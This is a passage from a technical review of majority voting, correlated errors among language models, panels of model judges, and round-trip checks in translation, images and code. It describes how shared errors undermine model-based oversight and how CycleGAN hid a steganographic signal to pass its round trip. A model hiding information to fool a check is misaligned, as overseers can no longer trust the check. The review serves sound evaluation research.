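| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, ten rises out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. But the ten comparisons involve only two models, so they aren't independent, and four of the ten intervals include zero. Althoubi's main evidence is that the index rose for both models on every benchmark.

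The index covers only problems with at least two wrong samples, and there were fewer of these with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such problems with reasoning off and 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems left, and the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124.

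Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers the 8B model gave on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence because the share of wrong samples also fell, from about 16% to 4%, and fewer wrong answers will take fewer different values.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the rise. If the listed answer to a question is wrong, a model that reasons well will keep giving the correct one, and the index will count this as a repeated error. Ding found a few such questions in GPQA. But the index also rose on AIME, where faulty keys are a less likely explanation because the official answers have had years of scrutiny.

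The results may agree with those of Karouzos and colleagues more than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing the Olmo Think model's reasoning did not restore the variety of its answers, and concluded that training had already fixed the range of answers in the weights. But they measured the spread of all answers, not just wrong ones, and they forced the model to skip a step it normally takes, whereas Qwen3 can run with or without reasoning. On mathematics, the Olmo model's answers did contradict each other more with reasoning suppressed, which they attribute to more varied wrong answers.

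In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Althoubi attributes the fact that high agreement was such a poor sign of correctness to the concentration of errors. That can't be the whole reason, since neither of the two small models in the study was trained for long reasoning.

### Why accuracy barely suffered

Voting should help less when wrong answers coincide more often, but relative to the room left for improvement, it helped the reasoning models at least as much as the others. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight recovered a quarter of that room in both groups of four models. On the other four benchmarks together, voting recovered 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the rest. The reasoning models did gain fewer points on MATH-500 (1.1 on average, against 3.5), but Althoubi rejects this comparison because they were already right about 96% of the time.

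With reasoning on, the wrong answers clustered more tightly, but there were fewer problems that a vote could get wrong. When most samples are correct, the correct answer wins however the errors are spread, so Althoubi counted the problems on which at most three of the eight samples were correct. Turning reasoning on cut their share from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons.

In part, this just means that the model was right more often. The count also includes problems with no correct sample, which voting could not have solved. When one to three samples were correct, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. That is consistent with clustered errors making voting worse, but the difference could be chance.

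Agreement remained a useful signal of correctness with reasoning on or off. For the 8B model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. On the other benchmarks, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving confident samples more weight is a natural response to clustered errors. Althoubi tried seven weighted votes, using signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning path, and a probe of the model's activations. Each was compared with a plain majority vote on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 tests. About 14 should look significant at the 5% level by chance, but only five did, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

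The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could rarely help. In the remaining 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so the plain vote was right at most 43.7% of the time. The overall gain is roughly 0.2 points. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but a single test on 83 to 500 problems could hardly detect a gain that small.

Turning reasoning on can also reverse a signal's effect. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for the 8B model, a high probability on the answer counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi suggests that, after a long reasoning path, this probability reflects how firmly the path has fixed the answer. The reversal did not appear in the 32B model.

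Other methods have had more success. CISC, a method by Taubenfeld and colleagues cited in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), weights each path by the model's own assessment of it. It matched or beat plain voting with fewer paths. Fu and colleagues discarded the least confident paths, an approach Althoubi did not test. Discarding helped one model a great deal and hurt another.

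### What the answer format contributes

With reasoning off, Qwen3's collision index was about 0.6 on both GPQA, which has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten, so the number of options explains little of the agreement. More likely, many questions have one especially tempting wrong option. The index was only 0.10 to 0.14 on AIME, where the model has to produce its own number, but AIME also differs from the other two in subject.

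Multiple choice also adds lucky guesses, which limit what any confidence signal can do. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1-K)c$. Even a perfect signal can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC is at most

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

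Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its readable GPQA answers right. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it couldn't solve a question, it could solve about 18% of them, and over half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Agreement can't distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones, which limits its AUROC to 0.735. It reached 0.605, which looks close to useless partly because the test was hard and had few options.

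### Five ways of counting votes

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consensus is Not Verification* that no way of counting votes can make up for shared errors. In March 2026 they tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, drawing 25 samples per question in each setting. Every question had two possible answers. The set included 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 100 each on general facts, common sense and future events.

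They compared a majority vote with four alternatives: taking the single most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected an answer to be, and picking the answer that gets more support than the voters predicted (the "surprisingly popular" rule).

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is then 92% for "yes" and 8% for "no". The rule picks "no" because its actual share, 20%, is higher than predicted. The rule needs a minority who know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake.

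No rule consistently beat a single sample. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and left GPT-OSS-120B at 80%. With only 100 questions, the margins of error were about ±8 points, so the tests could easily have missed modest gains. The questions about future events were also a weak test of voting, because single samples were right only 49% to 53% of the time and so had no clear lean toward the correct answer for a vote to amplify.

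The common-sense results look like a scoring error. Three models lost between 23 and 24 points when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues replaced a single sample with a vote. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%, which means its samples must have been right at least 38% of the time, on average, on the questions where the vote was wrong. Votes that close should often change between batches of samples. Yet across the models, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winner on only 1.5% of these questions.

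Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that leading models of the time had failed. If a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and we keep only the 30 it missed, it will score zero on those 30, and a similar model won't do much better. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7% on the exam, or two questions out of 35, and take it as evidence that models are systematically drawn to wrong answers. The result does suggest that the five models they tested share errors with the models that screened the questions, but it doesn't show that models usually prefer wrong answers on hard questions.

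The same selection can explain why reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave 80% accuracy on these questions. On a two-answer test where the crowd is nearly always wrong, reversing almost any rule based on the crowd's votes would do well.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also say that voting works in mathematics because verifiers can filter out wrong answers, but a majority vote uses no verifier. Wang and colleagues made their gains on GSM8K by counting answers alone. In Althoubi's study, a vote over eight samples improved all eight models' scores on MATH-500 by 0.6 to 5.0 points, and the correct answers were used only to grade the results.

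Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own figures suggest a better explanation, which is that voting works on MATH because the model's most common answer is usually right. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems, and the most common answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model. When it was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples, so more votes would not have helped.

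In one experiment, models were told to choose A, B, C or D after each of 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, so there was no correct answer. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall letter preferences predict and 1 when they always agree. The highest value for any pair was 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, that would mean they agreed about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

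Shared facts can't explain this, since the strings contain none. Similar training may have taught the models to react to the same cues, such as a capital C in the string. However, 0.35 was the maximum, not the average, and the experiment doesn't measure how much these reactions matter on questions that have an answer.

### Errors shared by different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

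Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, though neither company had announced any connection between them. Models with different brand names may therefore be the same model.

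Shared errors also affect the decisions people make with models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for the same job. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Competent human recruiters might also have rejected some of those applicants as unqualified.

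Raw agreement is a poor way to compare pairs of models, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the expected agreement. If two independent models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, the score is 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of just its final choice.

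Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, and a preliminary test suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

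### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' output, and a panel of judges seems safer than one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

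Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into an equivalent number of independent votes. For $k$ judges it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

On the main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best judge 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the answers. The judges averaged 67.5% on the main test, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a randomly chosen judge would on average.

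All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since it occurred for about 40% of the panel's correct verdicts and 10% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Ding's study of repeated samples found much lower ratios, from 1.2 to 1.9, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

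Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a judge that agrees with a large minority of people on one of these pairs isn't clearly wrong. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far below nine.

Judge models also make some of the same mistakes as the models they grade. Kim and colleagues found that a judge without an answer key overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, though, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

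*CulturalRiddles* (October 2026) reports more favourable results for model judges. Individual judges agreed with human raters almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. When two model judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the humans also disagreed 27% of the time, over eight times the rate when the judges agreed. Disagreement between judges was therefore a good reason to have a person check the answer. Agreement was less reliable evidence that the judges were right, since each judge rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

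### Changing the prompt, the model or the tool

Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the temperature made little difference to Kohli's panel of judges, which remained worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason first lowered the figure to 1.94, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors coincide.

In another paper from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues also tried rewording questions. Despite the paper's title, the models they tested were answering questions, not acting as judges. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions in their original form and in three altered versions, using up to ten types of change, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a new order of options. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

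Consistent answers were still right more often than inconsistent ones. About 93% of the correct answers passed the same threshold, making them about 1.5 times as likely to pass as wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues stress that the result hardly depended on the threshold, but this may be an artefact of the scoring. If they scaled the score in the usual way, one differing answer out of four would lower it from 1 to about 0.59, with no possible value in between, so any threshold between those values would give the same result.

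Altering a question can still expose some false agreement, as Ding's shuffled answer options did. Shuffling helps when samples agree because of an option's position, but it can't remove an error that the model makes however the question is worded.

The evidence on adding a second model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which both models were consistently wrong, 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the models' errors were independent. Some of that excess must come from questions that are hard for any model. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues compared two models, the second seldom repeated the first one's self-consistent errors. A second model can therefore catch many repeated errors, at least when it makes different mistakes.

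To find a pair of models whose errors are less correlated, it makes more sense to measure the correlation on questions with known answers than to choose models from different companies. In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective size to 1.93 votes. Differences in errors can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors.

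A different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8% of the wrong verdicts that a cheaper, specialised judge gave on medical conversations, compared with a baseline of 27.5%. The 55.8% figure is based on 92 errors.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend tools that bring in outside evidence, such as document search or code execution, though they didn't test any. The argument for tools is sound because a retrieved document or a failed test can contradict an assumption shared by all the samples. But the search queries and calculations still come from the model. If it misreads the coat problem and writes a program that adds 20% to the sale price, the program will return 48 every time.

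## What a round trip tests and how a bad output can pass

Unlike a majority vote, a round trip converts the output back and compares the result with the original input, so a mistake goes unnoticed only if the result is still close to that input.

Let $X$ be one form, such as English sentences, and $Y$ another, such as German sentences. The forward step $F$ converts an input $x$ from $X$ to $Y$, and the backward step $G$ converts the result back. The cycle-consistency score is

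$$s(x) = \text{sim}\big(x,\ G(F(x))\big)$$

where sim is a measure of similarity. The same formula covers captions and drawings, or an edit to a document and its reversal. We want to know whether $F(x)$ is correct, but the formula compares only $x$ and $G(F(x))$. The score therefore depends on $F$, $G$ and sim together, and a fault in any of them can change it.

Choosing the measure of similarity is difficult. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, points out that even two human translators would not return the original text word for word. BLEU, a common automatic measure, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) criticises it for penalising paraphrases.

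Measures of meaning can be too lenient instead. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested round trips on translated manuals for farm machinery. Clef, a model that compared the meanings of the original and returned sentences, scored most pairs as equivalent when one sentence said "must" and the other said "should", even though this change can turn a required safety step into a recommended one.

### The four outcomes

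A good translation passes the round trip if the translation back also works. One of the free online systems that Somers tried translated "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into reasonable Russian and then back into "The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak."

A good translation can also fail a round trip because the backward translation is bad, or because the target language doesn't express some detail in the original. Babelfish, another online system, gave acceptable Italian for "Select this link to look at our home page", but translated it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so a perfect Finnish translation of "She is a doctor" may come back as "He is a doctor".

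A bad translation fails a round-trip test if the error is still visible after the text is translated back. In a sentence about a court case, one system translated "made it clear" with a German verb for cleaning, and the English back-translation contained "cleans made". A reader would reject the result at once. But about two thirds of the original words were still there, and Somers calculated a BLEU score of 0.59 out of 1, so a check with a lenient threshold would accept it.

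A bad translation passes a round-trip test if the backward step undoes the error, or if the forward step copies text instead of translating it. Both happened when Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as the meaningless "melharuco para o tat". It translated "tit" as the name of a bird and left "tat" in English, and the translation back into English was exactly "tit for tat".

The backward step can also repair an error unrelated to copying. Oksanen weakened "must" to "should" in an Estonian version of the instruction "Used oil must be collected and disposed of". The model that translated it back wrote that used oil "must be collected", so a reviewer who knew only English would not have noticed the error.

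### How much a pass raises confidence

Suppose a model produces 100 translations, 80 of them correct, and 90% of the correct ones pass. Of the 20 wrong translations, 30% might also pass if the backward step makes different mistakes from the forward step, and 70% might pass if the two steps share a flaw.

| | 30% of wrong outputs pass | 70% of wrong outputs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that pass | 72 | 72 |
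| Wrong outputs that pass | 6 | 14 |
| Passing outputs that are correct | 92% | 84% |
| Failing outputs that are correct | 36% | 57% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With the shared flaw, a pass raises confidence from 80% to only 84%, and more than half of the translations that fail are correct. Someone who saw only the overall pass rates would probably still prefer this check, because it passes 86 translations, compared with 78 for the better check.

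### The signal hidden in CycleGAN's maps

CycleGAN, a 2017 method that turned photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, provides a clear example of a false pass. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network generated maps from photographs, and the other generated photographs from maps.

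The round trip reproduced new photographs almost perfectly. In one, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction exactly where they had been. A map normally leaves out such details, so the same map fits many photographs with different roofs and trees. The second network could not have recovered the dots from what was visible on the map.

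Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast in the generated maps and found fine texture in areas that had looked blank. They then added random noise to the maps before the backward step. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine texture rather than the visible roads and buildings.

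Another test showed that the texture worked as a code. Chu and colleagues added a tree at two places in a grass field in a photograph and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to a different map did not always produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the image.

Finally, they chose a target photograph and adjusted an unrelated map until the second network produced that photograph from it. Adding a faint pattern was enough for almost any map. A map of one place could therefore score very well as a map of another.

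Chu and colleagues made those mismatched maps deliberately. CycleGAN's own maps looked realistic, but the experiments did not measure their accuracy. Because a mismatched map could score so well, a high score was no evidence that a map was accurate.

The code developed because training adjusted both networks to improve the round trip. Training two translation systems separately doesn't reward such a code, though the systems can still share errors. Training on round trips doesn't always lead to hidden codes either. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that forward translations moved closer to human ones in every language tested, despite the risk it considered that a model rewarded only for its round trips would write nonsense as the intermediate translation.

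### Mappings that are not one-to-one

Noise or blur can destroy a hidden signal, but training still penalises the networks for losing details that the intermediate form cannot represent. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such content unmatchable. For example, place names on a map are unmatchable in a satellite image because nothing in the image corresponds to them.

StegoGAN gives unmatchable content a separate route. For the trip from a map to a satellite image and back, it works in four steps.

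1. A network converts the map into a grid of numbers $z$. A smaller network gives each number an unmatchability score between 0 and 1, and these scores form a mask $M$.
2. The mask splits the grid into two parts, where $\odot$ means multiplying the numbers position by position:

$$z_{\text{match}} = (1 - M) \odot z \qquad\qquad z_{\text{unmatch}} = M \odot z$$

3. The model draws the satellite image from $z_{\text{match}}$ alone, then adds faint noise to destroy any hidden signal.
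4. The backward step receives the noisy image together with $z_{\text{unmatch}}$, and rebuilds the map with its place names.

A penalty keeps most of the mask close to zero. Without it, the whole map could take the separate route, and the round trip would no longer test the satellite image.

The trip in the other direction has the opposite problem. A network trained to draw realistic maps from satellite images tends to invent place names, because real maps contain them. During training, StegoGAN supplies unmatchable content, such as place names, from a real map, so the network is not rewarded for inventing it. In Wu and colleagues' examples, other models added false place names and highways to maps and false tumours to MRI scans, while StegoGAN did not.

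A translation test can make a similar allowance by hand. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) left out puns and deliberate ambiguities because these rarely survive a round trip through another language. For nearly every remaining sentence, they wrote down the meaning that the round trip had to preserve, so "raining heavily" counts as a full success for "raining cats and dogs".

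### The dispute over round-trip translation

Ordinary users have long judged translation software by round trips, but specialists have distrusted the practice, as van Zaanen and Zwarts observe in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*. Somers tested whether the specialists were right by running four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online systems and back, then comparing the scores of the forward translations with those of the round trips. The correlation was −0.04 on BLEU and 0.61 on another measure of word overlap.

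He also tested whether round trips could show how difficult a text was to translate. The forward scores separated three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* and some weather forecasts, from three hard ones. The round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

The round trip often scored higher than the forward translation, and the gap was widest where the forward translation was worst. Somers attributes this to word-for-word translation, which these systems used when they could not analyse a sentence. It produced a poor translation, but the round trip still returned much the same English words.

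Somers overstates his results when he says round-trip translation is good for "Absolutely nothing", since a correlation of 0.61 is moderate. He concedes that both measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, and that human ratings might have given a different result.

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the early failures to copying. Statistical translation systems, which were common before neural networks, left unknown words in the original language. A copied word usually lowers the forward score but comes back intact, so copying can give a worse system a better round-trip score.

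To test the effect of copying unknown words, Zhuo and colleagues built statistical translation systems for six language directions, with some systems copying these words and others dropping them. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU scores was between −0.90 and −1.00 for systems that copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 for systems that dropped them.

A few outlying scores may have produced the near-perfect values, since the rank correlations without copying ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Still, the rank correlation rose in all six directions when copying stopped, which supports the copying explanation.

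Neural systems copy less, and most of the words they do copy are names that should stay the same. Zhuo and colleagues used round-trip scores to predict the forward scores of three neural systems across many language pairs, and the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.80 to 0.96. The method was less reliable for some groups of languages. The correlation was only 0.22 for one system's translations from moderately resourced languages into poorly resourced ones.

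Each of these scores is an average over a test set, so it can help show which languages a system handles badly, but not whether a particular sentence is right. Oksanen's review of earlier work describes the same limit for measures of meaning, which agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (Crone, Power and Weldon, 2021) also compared meanings rather than words, and its method performed worse than the best alternatives of the time.

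### Round trips as a test of language models

Round trips have become more attractive for testing large language models because they need no human translations. The judge also just compares two English texts, so it doesn't need to know the other language better than the model under test does.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. The comparison covered only three models, each with and without reasoning. With six items and no ties, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. LMArena users rate answers to their own requests, so their ratings don't show whether the translations in the test were correct.

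Skorobogat and colleagues then tried 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other features that had caused trouble for round trips. The ranking of models stayed much the same, and the researchers conclude that modern models largely overcome the old criticisms. But the second set of round trips can contain the same kind of false passes as the first, so similar rankings don't rule out false passes.

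The manual inspection by Skorobogat and colleagues is better evidence. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often kept the awkwardness in the back-translation instead of correcting it, but the researchers don't say how often this happened.

Burkert and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that errors in the two steps could cancel out. They had each of 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Their model judges agreed fairly well with professional linguists on 300 round trips, with a correlation of 0.78. But the linguists compared only the original English with the returned English, so the agreement doesn't validate the translations in between.

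In another part of the same benchmark, Burkert and colleagues asked the models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models tended to accept faulty sentences. Linguists had written these sentences to trick models, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to spot. Still, a model that overlooks a mistake in Finnish may well translate the sentence back into flawless English.

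*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) compared round trips with other ways of finding errors. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Translating the English back into Pali added only a little information about which translations were wrong.

Grading by stronger models worked best. A reviewer who checked the 10% of translations that these graders rated riskiest would have found 81.6% of the major errors. Other language models had decided what counted as a major error, but grading also worked best when Metzger judged 500 translations by hand. Graders no stronger than the translators did clearly worse, so round trips may still be useful for testing the strongest models, which have no stronger grader.

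### When the backward step repairs the error

Oksanen measured false passes by planting 5,332 errors in human translations of two manuals into 24 languages. A small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the altered passages back into English. Oksanen tested the original model and versions fine-tuned on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. The table shows how often the planted errors were still visible in the English.

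| Planted error | Visible with the original model (%) | Visible after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97 | 93 |
| Changed unit | 100 | 88 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70 | 60 |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94 | 30 |
| Negation removed | 85 | 66 |

After fine-tuning, the model restored the original obligation in 62% of the weakened instructions, up from 3%, and garbled another 8%. Its score on a standard measure of translation quality also rose, from 80.0 to 84.9 on the unaltered text, so choosing a back-translator by that score would have meant picking the version that hid more errors.

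The training data helps explain the change. In 40% of the training pairs whose English version contained an obligation such as "must", the other language had no equivalent wording, often because it phrases instructions differently. The model could therefore learn to write "must" regardless of the translation's wording. Memorisation probably contributed too, since fine-tuned models hid 71% to 73% of weakened obligations in passages similar to the training text, compared with 37% to 49% in new passages.

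About 76% of the unaltered translations passed with the original model and 82% with the fine-tuned one. Dividing these rates by the share of weakened obligations that each version hid gives a likelihood ratio of about 25 before fine-tuning and 1.3 after, which is as low as in the shared-flaw example. These estimates are rough because Oksanen used somewhat different rules for altered and unaltered passages, and some unaltered translations may have contained real errors.

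The study covers one small model and one manufacturer, and planted errors may differ from those translators make. It also used automatic rules to determine whether an error was visible. But when Oksanen checked a sample without knowing which version of the model produced each translation, the weakened obligation was visible in all 9 cases from the original model and none of the 9 from the fine-tuned one.

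General translation systems may be safer for back-translation than ones trained on similar documents. Oksanen cites a study in which back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. In another study, with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations.

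Oksanen also trained the same small model to compare the English with the translation and report any difference. This checker found 90% of the planted errors, compared with 67% for round trips through the fine-tuned model. Both figures exclude removed conditions, which the automatic rules could not judge reliably in round trips. On 500 real, unaltered Finnish passages, however, 19 of the checker's 20 alerts were false, mostly because it flagged normal Finnish phrasing as a weakened obligation or a missing negation.

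## Round trips in code, documents and question answering

Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is hard, but two programs are easier to compare because a computer can run both. A round trip through code can therefore end with a test of what the code does, regardless of how it is written.

### Describing code and writing it again

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) used this idea to build a four-step test of language models.

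1. The model reads a passage of code within its file and describes it in at most 128 characters.
2. A program deletes the passage and puts the description in its place as a comment.
3. The same model writes new code to fit the comment.
4. The project's unit tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves, run on the result.

With $N_f$ descriptions of the passage $x$ and $N_b$ new versions of the code from each description, round-trip correctness is the average score:

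$$\text{RTC}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b} \sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \text{sim}(x, \hat{x}_{ij})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the $j$-th version written from description $i$, and sim is 1 if that version passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and one version from each.

In one example, the deleted code updated a count of recently seen items once a list was full. Gemini Pro's first description left out the condition that the list be full, and the code written from it failed. The second included the condition, and its code passed. The third was wrong and its code failed, so the passage scored 1/3. In both failures, the new code was a reasonable reading of a bad description, and the test should catch bad descriptions.

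Some code is so predictable that a model can restore it without a description. For example, the name `is_palindrome` makes a function's body easy to guess. To control for this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with the comment "TODO: Implement." and ran the backward step again. They call the difference between the two scores the forward lift, and it measures how much the descriptions contribute to the score.

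The table gives results for five of the seven models tested on HumanEval. The ordinary score is the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt from a human-written description. The fourth column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Ordinary score (%) | Round trip with description (%) | Without description (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
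| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Gemini Nano 2 would have earned about four fifths of its score with no description, so its passes are weak evidence of how well it describes code. DeepSeek-Coder's descriptions account for three quarters of its score.

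Across the seven models, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with ordinary scores, both on HumanEval and on ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. The two scores ranked the models in the same order except for one swap of neighbours on HumanEval and two on ARCADE. (The paper gives Spearman rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.81, but those are values of Kendall's tau, a different measure. Spearman's would be 0.96 and 0.93.) Bigger models tend to do better at everything, which alone could produce this correlation, but the two scores also rose together across three PaLM 2 models of the same size.

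The test is useful mainly because it works on code for which nobody has written benchmark problems. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 passages from 58 open-source Python projects, after discarding passages whose deletion didn't change any test result. Scores varied widely between projects, which HumanEval's short exercises could not have revealed. They were highest on a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest on a tool that analyses other programs.

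They also tried the method on 1,000 edits from code reviews, where the model describes a change and then applies its own description to the old code. These edits had no unit tests, so the scores depended heavily on the choice of similarity measure. Gemini Pro scored 12.9% and Gemini Nano 2 scored 5.2% by exact match. The models scored 73.7% and 72.3% by BLEU, which measures shared runs of words, because any edit leaves most of the code unchanged and even a wrong one looks similar.

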